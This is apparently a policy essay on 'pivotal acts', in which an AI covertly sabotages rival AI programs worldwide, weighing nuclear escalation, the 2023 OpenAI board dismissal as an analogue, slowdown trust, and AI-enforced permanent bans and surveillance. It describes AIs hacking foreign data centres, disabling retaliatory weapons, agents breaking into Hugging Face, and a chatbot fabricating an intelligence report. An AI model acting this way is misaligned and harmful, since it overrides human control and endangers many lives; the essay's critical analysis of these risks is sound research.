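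In the third hour, the head of government telephones the leader of the country he most suspects. That leader, who knows nothing about the company's operation, denies everything, just as a leader who had ordered the attack would.

Around the fourth hour, the armed forces go on alert, disperse their aircraft and send submarines to sea. The other country's satellites detect the movements. Its leaders can't explain them, so they put their own forces on alert, and the first government takes this as confirmation.

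By the sixth hour, the leaders have to judge whether they face an operation against AI or the opening of a war. Their conclusion depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose that on an ordinary day they would put the chance of their rival starting a war at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of its attacking only their AI program at 1 in 100. If the failures look the same in both cases, then once they have ruled out accidents and criminals, the probability of war is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), about 9 percent. During a crisis over Taiwan, they might already put the chance of war at 1 in 50. With the chance of an AI-only attack unchanged, the probability of war becomes 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), about 67 percent. Officials who had never seriously considered an attack limited to AI, and gave it 1 chance in 10,000, would conclude even on an ordinary day that war was about 91 percent likely.

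MAIM has an advantage here. If every government knows that rivals may sabotage AI programs and nothing else, its officials will think of that explanation for an attack sooner. A company's secret operation lacks this advantage. The operator could broadcast that it is attacking only AI, but a state starting a war would have every reason to send the same message. Leaving military networks visibly untouched or depositing a list of targets with a neutral party in advance would be more convincing, but either would make the operation easier to stop.

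The government can wait, strike the operator's data centres, or strike the host country's forces. The host country could mistake a strike on the data centres for a strike on its forces, because the data centres are on its territory, the operator may have spread copies of the AI over dozens of sites, and a ballistic missile with an ordinary warhead looks the same on radar as one with a nuclear warhead. A cyberattack would be less ambiguous, but the AI has just shown that it is better at hacking than the government's hackers. Waiting leaves open the chance of an innocent explanation, but it also gives the AI time to finish, and perhaps to disable the weapons the government could have used to retaliate.

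RAND ran exercises about the first days after a country develops AGI, and participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the United States could carry out only by bypassing normal government processes. Those processes involve lawyers, analysts and foreign ministries that might notice a mistake. Leaders who thought they had only hours would probably consult fewer of them.

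### What nuclear doctrine says about attacks without nuclear weapons

The United States and Russia both threaten to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the extreme circumstances in which the country might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and on nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems. The 2022 review dropped that list, but kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent against "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

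Under its 2020 doctrine, one of the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons is an attack on critical government or military sites, "disruption of which would undermine nuclear forces response actions" in the official English translation. The revision that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 keeps this condition and lowers the threshold for conventional attacks, from those that threaten the existence of the state to those that critically threaten its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

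China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Some foreign analysts doubt it would keep that promise if someone attacked its nuclear forces by non-nuclear means.

None of these texts mentions AI data centres, and an attack on a company that trains chatbots would probably fall outside them. But an AI carrying out a pivotal act has to find every rival program, so it must also search military networks, where a government would hide its own. The doctrines do cover intrusions into those networks. An AI ordered to burn every chip of the kind used to train AI models would also destroy El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The United States uses it to check by simulation that its nuclear weapons still work.

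The operator therefore faces a trade-off between thoroughness and the risk of nuclear retaliation. An operation that avoids everything near the nuclear forces may leave a military AI program intact, but a complete one would give the target state grounds, under published doctrine, to consider a nuclear response.

Rendall and his co-authors warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state in a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. A government that discovers an intruder in its data centres will ask whether the same intruder is in its missile warning system, and nobody can quickly prove that it isn't. Rendall and his colleagues also note that some analysts expect advanced AI to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make missile defence reliable enough to cancel a rival's deterrent. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think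 that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Even if Fearon is right, the fear of losing their deterrent could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent incident shows how a professional military can fail to catch a mistake of this kind. In the spring of 2026, at the height of the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship by force. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a report for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) cited the incident to argue that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters and neglects real ones.

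An analyst, who Biddle says worked at US Special Operations Command, had asked an AI chatbot about data on the ship's cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot combined classified and public information and invented the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the text into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command, where commanders treated it like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely and found the error.

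The evidence is limited. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source said the report had "almost started a war", and Biddle suggests the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive more cautiously expected a significant diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead. This view seems better, since China has been through collisions and seizures at sea without going to war.

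The episode is useful evidence about how false information travels, although it involved no attack on an AI program and China misread nothing. The report had the right format, came through the usual channel and described something people feared, and aircraft took off before anyone checked its source. Officials caught the mistake because a ship moves slowly and they had time to reread the document. They would have much less time if data centres were failing by the hour, and far more of their information would have passed through AI systems, some of which the attacker might control. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed services have no common rules for catching them.

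### Answers short of war

Most governments would look for a reply that hurt the operator without starting a nuclear war. The quickest could come from the operator's own country. If a company had attacked a foreign power without permission, its government would want to prove that it had not ordered the attack, most obviously by sending police or soldiers into the laboratory, cutting the power and handing over the records. Biddle notes that the American Congress was already considering a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems after the much smaller break-ins of 2026.

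Seizure would work only if every copy of the AI were on machines the host government could reach. It would also give that government a system capable of disarming the world, which may not reassure the state whose data centres had failed. That state would probably demand that its own inspectors see the system destroyed. The host government would hesitate, because it would be giving up the most powerful technology in the world while others were free to build it again.

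Sanctions are slower, but they suit a dispute with incomplete evidence because a government can lift them if it turns out to be wrong. The AI industry is vulnerable to them because it depends on a few chip factories and on refined rare-earth metals that come mostly from China. But sanctions would do little against an operator whose AI was about to finish its work, and a country that had just lost its data centres would be poorly placed to fight an economic war.

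The most lasting response would be an emergency AI program. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States created a military research agency and NASA within a year, although Sputnik had harmed nobody. A state that had been attacked would have a stronger case for spending heavily on AI and suspending safety rules. Rendall et al. note that in 2024 a US congressional commission had already recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

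This kind of failure would be especially damaging with China. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and Rendall and his colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If an American operation against Chinese laboratories were exposed half finished, it could convince China's leaders that superintelligence determines who rules, and leave them with enough chips and engineers to pursue it. The Osirak raid had a similar effect on Iraq, though Iraq had far fewer resources.

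A victim might also try to steal the attacker's AI. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to do this if China is first, and China could plan the same. Theft would restore some balance without any bombing, but it would give a dangerous system to a second government that was angry, in a hurry and unfamiliar with the system's faults.

States could also prepare so that no government has to decide in the first hours. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for making the American AI industry resilient enough for the country to withstand a rival's lead or an attack without striking first. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less likely to launch in a panic once each had forces that could survive a surprise attack. Spare chips, offline copies of models and hospitals that can run without the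 cloud would serve a similar purpose. Frelinger and Mueller focus on stability between states, but the same preparations would also make a pivotal act harder to complete, because an AI would have more to find and destroy. A government that knew it could recover would also have less reason to fire while its data centres were still failing.

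## OpenAI's board in November 2023: trust after a failed unilateral act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that merely intending a pivotal act damages an organisation and frightens its rivals. Nobody has observed a laboratory planning such an act. The closest real event is the OpenAI board's dismissal of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A small group acted without warning, in the name of a mission to benefit humanity, and had to reinstate him within five days.

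### The harm of merely planning one

Critch asks readers to imagine an institution that intends to use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. It might hack into competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to break their hardware, or threaten to do either unless they close.

Such an institution would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects other organisations to notice this and stop working with it. He also expects distrust inside the team as it grows, because its members will no longer all know each other and a new colleague who questions the plan will look like a potential traitor. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, so anyone who wants to wait will find it hard to hold the others back.

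Former employees would carry news of the plan to other companies, whose staff would then fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch thinks that frightened companies would race harder and take more risks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he adds that a chief executive might worry about employees prepared to break into other companies for the greater good, since one of them might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

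Loose talk can have a similar effect. Critch had often met people who said some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some backed down when he pressed them, but at least a dozen meant it. A rival who heard such a remark second-hand would have no way to tell whether the speaker meant it.

These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a laboratory that suffered in this way. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy he was criticising. The fear he describes among companies might also lead a state to strike a foreign laboratory once it learned of such a plan, though companies have milder ways to respond.

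### Emergency tools and pivotal processes

Critch objects to AI companies planning to build and use tools for destroying hardware, but he thinks humanity should develop such tools for emergencies, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a reckless state that is building one. An electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, for instance, would do less harm than bombs.

He accepts that a careless AGI project could cause human extinction and that somebody has to stop it. But he denies that the first company to build a safe AGI must therefore be the one to stop it. Long before it builds one, the company will probably have developed other startling capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and who can then help bring in regulation.

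Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own territories. Critch considers the process safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to fear a single group, though he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

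The most common reply is that governments are even less likely to act. One commenter on the first post denied that supporters of pivotal acts were committing a fallacy, saying that they were more pessimistic about persuading global institutions and that "Humanity should do X" was not a plan. Other critics pointed out that as of 2022 governments had not agreed on a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its danger is much easier to understand than that of AI and far less money is at stake.

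Yudkowsky replied that Critch's process sounded gentler only because Critch had described it vaguely. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who resisted. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Later commenters also objected that an emitter fired at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia would look much like a missile attack, and that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complex enough for that AI to hack.

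Critch's argument is mainly about who holds the force needed to control every computer on Earth, and how everyone else finds out. Yudkowsky is right that the amount of force is about the same whether one institution does it or fifty. But if parliaments debate an emitter network, its opponents can amend it, inspect it or refuse to join, which they can't do if a company acts in secret. Yudkowsky's own 2026 proposal, in which allied governments would publicly announce which data centres they are prepared to bomb, comes close to a pivotal process that states openly what force it would use. It is still disputed whether governments would agree to anything like this in time.

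Another commenter described a trade-off that Critch liked, in which the less political ability a group has, the more technical ability it needs to change the world. The OpenAI board lost its political support over a single weekend. The operators of a failed pivotal act would similarly lose most of their political ability, just as their technology had proved insufficient.

### Five days in November

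OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a business that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. The board's independent directors owned no shares, so that they could put the mission ahead of profit.

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, from the board. They also dismissed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote in that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with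 the board", but gave no example.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, learned of Altman's dismissal one minute before the public did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). It soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. By Monday hundreds of staff had signed a letter telling the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported. By the end of that day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

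On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI announced a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told his staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

The staff's reaction reflected their own interests as well as their judgment of the board's case. Many employees expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that the crisis endangered, and Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they risked little by threatening to resign. But the board had asked them to accept the removal of a popular leader on the basis of one sentence, which gave them nothing to weigh against these interests.

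### Candour, not safety

The board cited Altman's lack of candour, not the safety of OpenAI's products, as its reason for removing him. OpenAI's rules gave the board the power to do this, and no AI was involved in making or carrying out the decision. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for the last two of the five days, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

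An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They had acted in haste, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

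Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Still, the findings do not entirely favour Altman, since Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

The board's complaint about Altman's candour was more closely tied to safety than the summary suggests. In 2024 Toner said in an interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Directors cannot oversee a chief executive's work on AGI if they cannot rely on what he tells them. But no particular danger prompted the board to act, and it did not tell the public that one had.

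### What the witnesses added

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He accuses Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, and the trial began in the spring of 2026.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until several directors had left the board and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a form that would disappear after reading, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions go away.

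Most of the evidence in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, and her claim that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review. He did not check either claim with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters.

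Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also misjudged how the staff would react, even though he had helped found the company. He said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Relations among the four directors were weak from the start. Sutskever testified that he had seldom spoken with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He thought an article in which Toner criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he had at one point supported removing her from the board. After the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

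Toner's answer has a basis in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project comes close to AGI first. But the employees would have borne the consequences of acting on her view, and they had no say in the decision. The operators of a pivotal act would demand far greater sacrifices from people with even less say.

Other witnesses supported part of the board's case. Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied being dishonest.

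The directors might have kept some support if they had shown the staff this evidence in November 2023, but preparing in secret made that difficult. Secrecy protected the plan from Altman, but it also prevented the directors from checking their facts, finding allies and learning how others would react. A pivotal act needs far stricter secrecy, and its operators would have to guess how foreign governments, rather than their own colleagues, would react.

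Two of Critch's predictions fit the case fairly well. The four directors had little trust in one another, and one changed sides within three days. They also hurried, though Sutskever attributed this to inexperience rather than fear that the chance would pass. Critch's prediction that rivals would be frightened does not fit, since OpenAI's closest rival saw an opportunity.

### Suspicion of people who shared their views

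On the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI leaders, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

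Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever to confirm that Toner had once had ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research; that the foundation had ties to Holden Karnofsky; and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sutskever confirmed most of this, some of it only vaguely. These connections are not evidence of a plot, since the people who worry about AI risk are a small group who tend to know, employ and marry each other. But after the failed move against Altman, a lawyer could present ordinary acquaintance as a possible motive.

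Within days, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and which has long supported work on AI safety. Toner and McCauley both had links to it. The board had not mentioned effective altruism or safety, yet people who held similar views and had no part in the decision had to defend themselves over it.

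The dismissal also drew criticism of OpenAI's structure, which let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors (Fortune, 2023). That structure was meant to restrain the company. The new board kept the legal power to dismiss Altman and added a whistleblower hotline and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. But any director considering using that power now knows how quickly staff and investors defeated the last attempt.

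Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers later left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling superhuman AI, left the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, another co-founder, joined Leike at Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October.

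There is little evidence that the failed dismissal caused these departures. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Leike complained about priorities and his team's share of computing power, and he might have left whoever sat on the board. But the crisis probably contributed by leaving employees with complaints like Leike's fewer people to take them to, since three directors had lost their seats after trying to restrain Altman.

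### The president's suspicion

Distrust of safety-minded people had spread to the White House by 2026, though not because of the OpenAI board. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). He meant that Anthropic was frightening the public to win rules that would suit its own business and hold back smaller competitors.

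In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump suggested possible further limits on AI development, according to Semafor, while more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

Two days later Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* quotes him as saying Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The previous day he had told reporters that "negative forces"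 were raising the issue, according to Schwartz's *Trump says AI doesn’t need more guardrails despite industry warnings*. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reports that Sacks questioned whether the motive for slowing down was "purely altruistic".

Trump did not say what the hidden aim was, and his posts contain no evidence of one. He also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to remove safety restrictions for the Department of Defense. His question about bankruptcy weakens the theory of self-interest, because rules that ruin an industry are unlikely to enrich its leaders. A milder suspicion is more reasonable, because the leading companies could well gain from a slowdown that keeps others behind, and their leaders have not proved that this plays no part in their thinking.

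The public has similar doubts. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over". So far there has been no secret plan to expose. If a company that had campaigned for a slowdown were found to have an AI sabotaging its competitors, the conspiracy Trump alleged would be real, and everyone who signed the petition would have to explain that they were not part of it.

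### Why a slowdown depends on trust

Amodei wrote that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. Altman agreed that this was needed and added that the companies would want the government's help with international coordination. Each participant would give up some of its lead on the understanding that the others were doing the same.

Consider a company that is deciding whether to slow down alongside a competitor. Let B be what it gains if both slow down, D what it loses if it slows down while the competitor secretly carries on, and h the probability that the competitor keeps its word. If refusing leaves the company where it is, slowing down is worthwhile when hB is greater than (1 − h)D, which means

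h > D / (B + D)

If a company would lose four times as much by being deceived as it would gain from joint restraint, restraint is worthwhile only if the company is more than 80 percent confident that its competitor will also hold back.

An exposed pivotal act would lower that confidence even in competitors that had nothing to do with it. As an invented example, suppose the company starts with a 10 percent suspicion that people who worry about AI risk generally accept secret force as a last resort. If they do, it thinks any laboratory they run has a 50 percent chance of attempting it. If they don't, the chance is 2 percent. Its confidence in each such laboratory is then about 93 percent, enough for an agreement. If one of these laboratories is then caught making an attempt, Bayes' rule raises the 10 percent suspicion to about 74 percent. Confidence in every other laboratory run by people with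 the same views falls to about 63 percent, and the agreement collapses. A company that knew its competitors well would lose less confidence.

The events of September 2026 suggest that trust can recover from a smaller failure. Altman publicly supported Amodei less than three years after Anthropic had discussed taking over OpenAI in Altman's absence. But nobody attacked anyone in 2023, the directors acted lawfully, and an outside review and then a court took evidence on the events. After a covert attack by an AI, the victims might not accept any investigator's account, and people who shared the attackers' views would have trouble proving that they had not known about it.

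The people in charge of AI companies already distrust each other with sole control. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". According to Altman, a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, Musk had suggested that control of OpenAI might pass to his children if he died. Sutskever said in his deposition that choosing who would be in charge of AGI would be like choosing between politicians, and that a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

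Independent inspection is the usual substitute for trust, and Amodei and Altman both promised to admit outside evaluators. Altman said they would have "employee-like access", which would let them see whether a company was holding back but would also put them in a good position to sabotage it. Many people qualified for this work come from the same small community as the laboratories' own safety researchers. If members of that community were caught attempting a pivotal act, a company or a foreign government would have reason to treat each evaluator as a possible saboteur, like the employee with the thumb drive in Critch's example.

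## A permanent ban enforced by an AI: errors that cannot be undone

Suppose a pivotal act succeeds. The AI closes every rival program, no government retaliates, and the operators keep control of the AI. The operators would still have to ban new programs, because chip makers can rebuild their factories and thousands of people know how to train a large model. An AI could enforce the ban for as long as its operators wanted, and perhaps much longer, so any mistake in the ban could last just as long.

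### Why one operation is not enough

A ban on dangerous AI needs a limit on training runs, and that limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. MIRI's technical governance team has written a draft treaty with such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Like *The Price of Progress*, they put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about threefold. To hold ability constant, the limit has to fall at the same rate. After t years it should be

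L = 10^24 / 3^t

which is about 4 × 10^21 operations after five years and 2 × 10^19 after ten.

Scher and his co-authors estimate that 16 H100 chips running at a realistic speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table uses their estimate to work out how long a forbidden run would take later on.

| Years after the ban | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
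|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2 | 1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 2 × 10^19 | 18 minutes | 5 hours |

The draft lets people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring because breaking the rules with that hardware would take two years, which is too long for most violators to wait. To keep the wait at two years, governments would have to lower the limit to a single H100 after two and a half years. After ten years the limit would be about a quarter of a trillion operations a second, less than a recent phone's graphics processor can do. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They don't know whether anyone could monitor such machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

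The trend might slow under a ban, since researchers who cannot run large experiments learn less. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the limit after ten years would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, or almost two weeks' work for 16 H100s. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer design alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside deep learning might need far less computing from the start, and monitors might have no warning.

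The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, including research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient chip designs. Watching the researchers looks easier than watching every computer, at least at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. As the computing power needed shrinks, more of those people become able to break the ban. Human inspectors could not follow them all, but copies of an AI might, which is the main reason to give the job to an AI.

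### What the wording would fix in place

An AI enforcing a ban on AI needs a definition of what is banned. The draft treaty defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or action in the physical, social or digital world. According to its commentary, this is possibly too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition. A narrower definition that covered only machine learning would leave researchers free to look for other routes to superintelligence.

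Exemptions are just as hard. The draft allows special permission for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and lighter inspection for data centres that are sensitive for national security. Under a pivotal act, the operators would have to exempt at least one system, the enforcer, which would be more capable than anything it banned. They would also have to decide who judges when the world is ready for superintelligence. If they built their own idea of a good future into the criteria for that judgment, later generations would have to meet standards set by people who might have been dead for centuries.

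People usually correct a bad legal definition because it causes visible trouble, but a ban on research hides some of the trouble it causes. The draft mentions connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as a field that governments might one day restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If an enforcer banned it by mistake, nobody would make the medical discoveries that could have justified an exemption. A ban could also stop alignment researchers from training the models they need to show that alignment works, so there would never be enough evidence to lift it.

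The cost depends on how quickly someone can correct the mistake. Let a mistake cost c a year, and let u be the chance in any year that someone corrects it. The expected total cost is then

c / u

With a 20 percent chance of correction each year, the mistake does five years' worth of harm on average. With a 1 percent chance, it does a hundred years' worth. If nobody can amend the enforcer's instructions, the yearly chance of correction, u, is zero and the harm continues until the ban ends.

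### How long an AI-run institution could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of its examples of such a goal is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which closely resembles a ban on rival AI.

They first argue that people pass on their values imperfectly and that written rules leave much to interpretation. An AI-run institution could instead store whole artificial minds and ask them what the original rules imply in a new situation. Error correction, which lets computers detect and repair damaged data, would keep the stored copies exact, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

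The institution would also need staff who stay loyal. Human employees have their own desires, but AI systems could do every job instead. Some of these systems might change their goals as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy with the original values or have many copies with slightly different experiences vote. If each of five copies had an independent 1 percent chance of having changed its goals, the chance that at least three had changed, enough to control the vote, would be about 1 in 100,000.

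Voting removes only random errors. If the original instructions were wrong, all five copies would vote for the same mistake. The methods that preserve a good rule would preserve a bad one equally well. A very cautious institution could also forbid anything that might destabilize its values. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that halt progress in philosophy, or even all technological progress.

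Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and aims to keep it. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and could watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution, or leaving for unsettled parts of space. On these assumptions, Finnveden and his co-authors think that little besides an alien civilisation or running out of usable resources would end the institution.

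The conditions are hard to meet. Nobody has solved alignment, and the three authors expect that misaligned systems could end up in charge if people kept building stronger AI without solving it. They judge it only "more likely than not" that an institution could eliminate its own internal drift. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and accept that almost nobody might choose to build one they could not later change. The enforcer of an AI ban would not automatically dominate the world militarily and economically, although it would have just disabled the rival AI projects most likely to challenge it.

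For a pivotal act, the trillion-year claim matters less than the weaker claim that an enforcer could last a century. That would be long enough to outlive everybody who had approved its instructions, and it would require far less perfect memory and loyalty than lasting a million years.

### The case for lasting surveillance

The best-known argument that the world may need permanent monitoring does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. He asks what would happen if the urn also held a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

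He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the reason for the ban, and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under informant networks, frequent police raids and constant digital monitoring.

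Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by small groups, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have varied motives, including a few who would destroy everyone else even if it ruined them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

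As the training limit fell, AI would become more like Bostrom's imaginary bomb made with glass and a battery. A few governments can control a dangerous model while it needs a huge data centre, but if it needed only five hours on one chip, they would face the same problem as with the bomb. Bostrom thinks full protection against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases set up before the invention. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a summary on a mailing list, describes his example of a "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that would transmit encrypted sound and video. At $140 each, the tags would cost less than one percent of world output.

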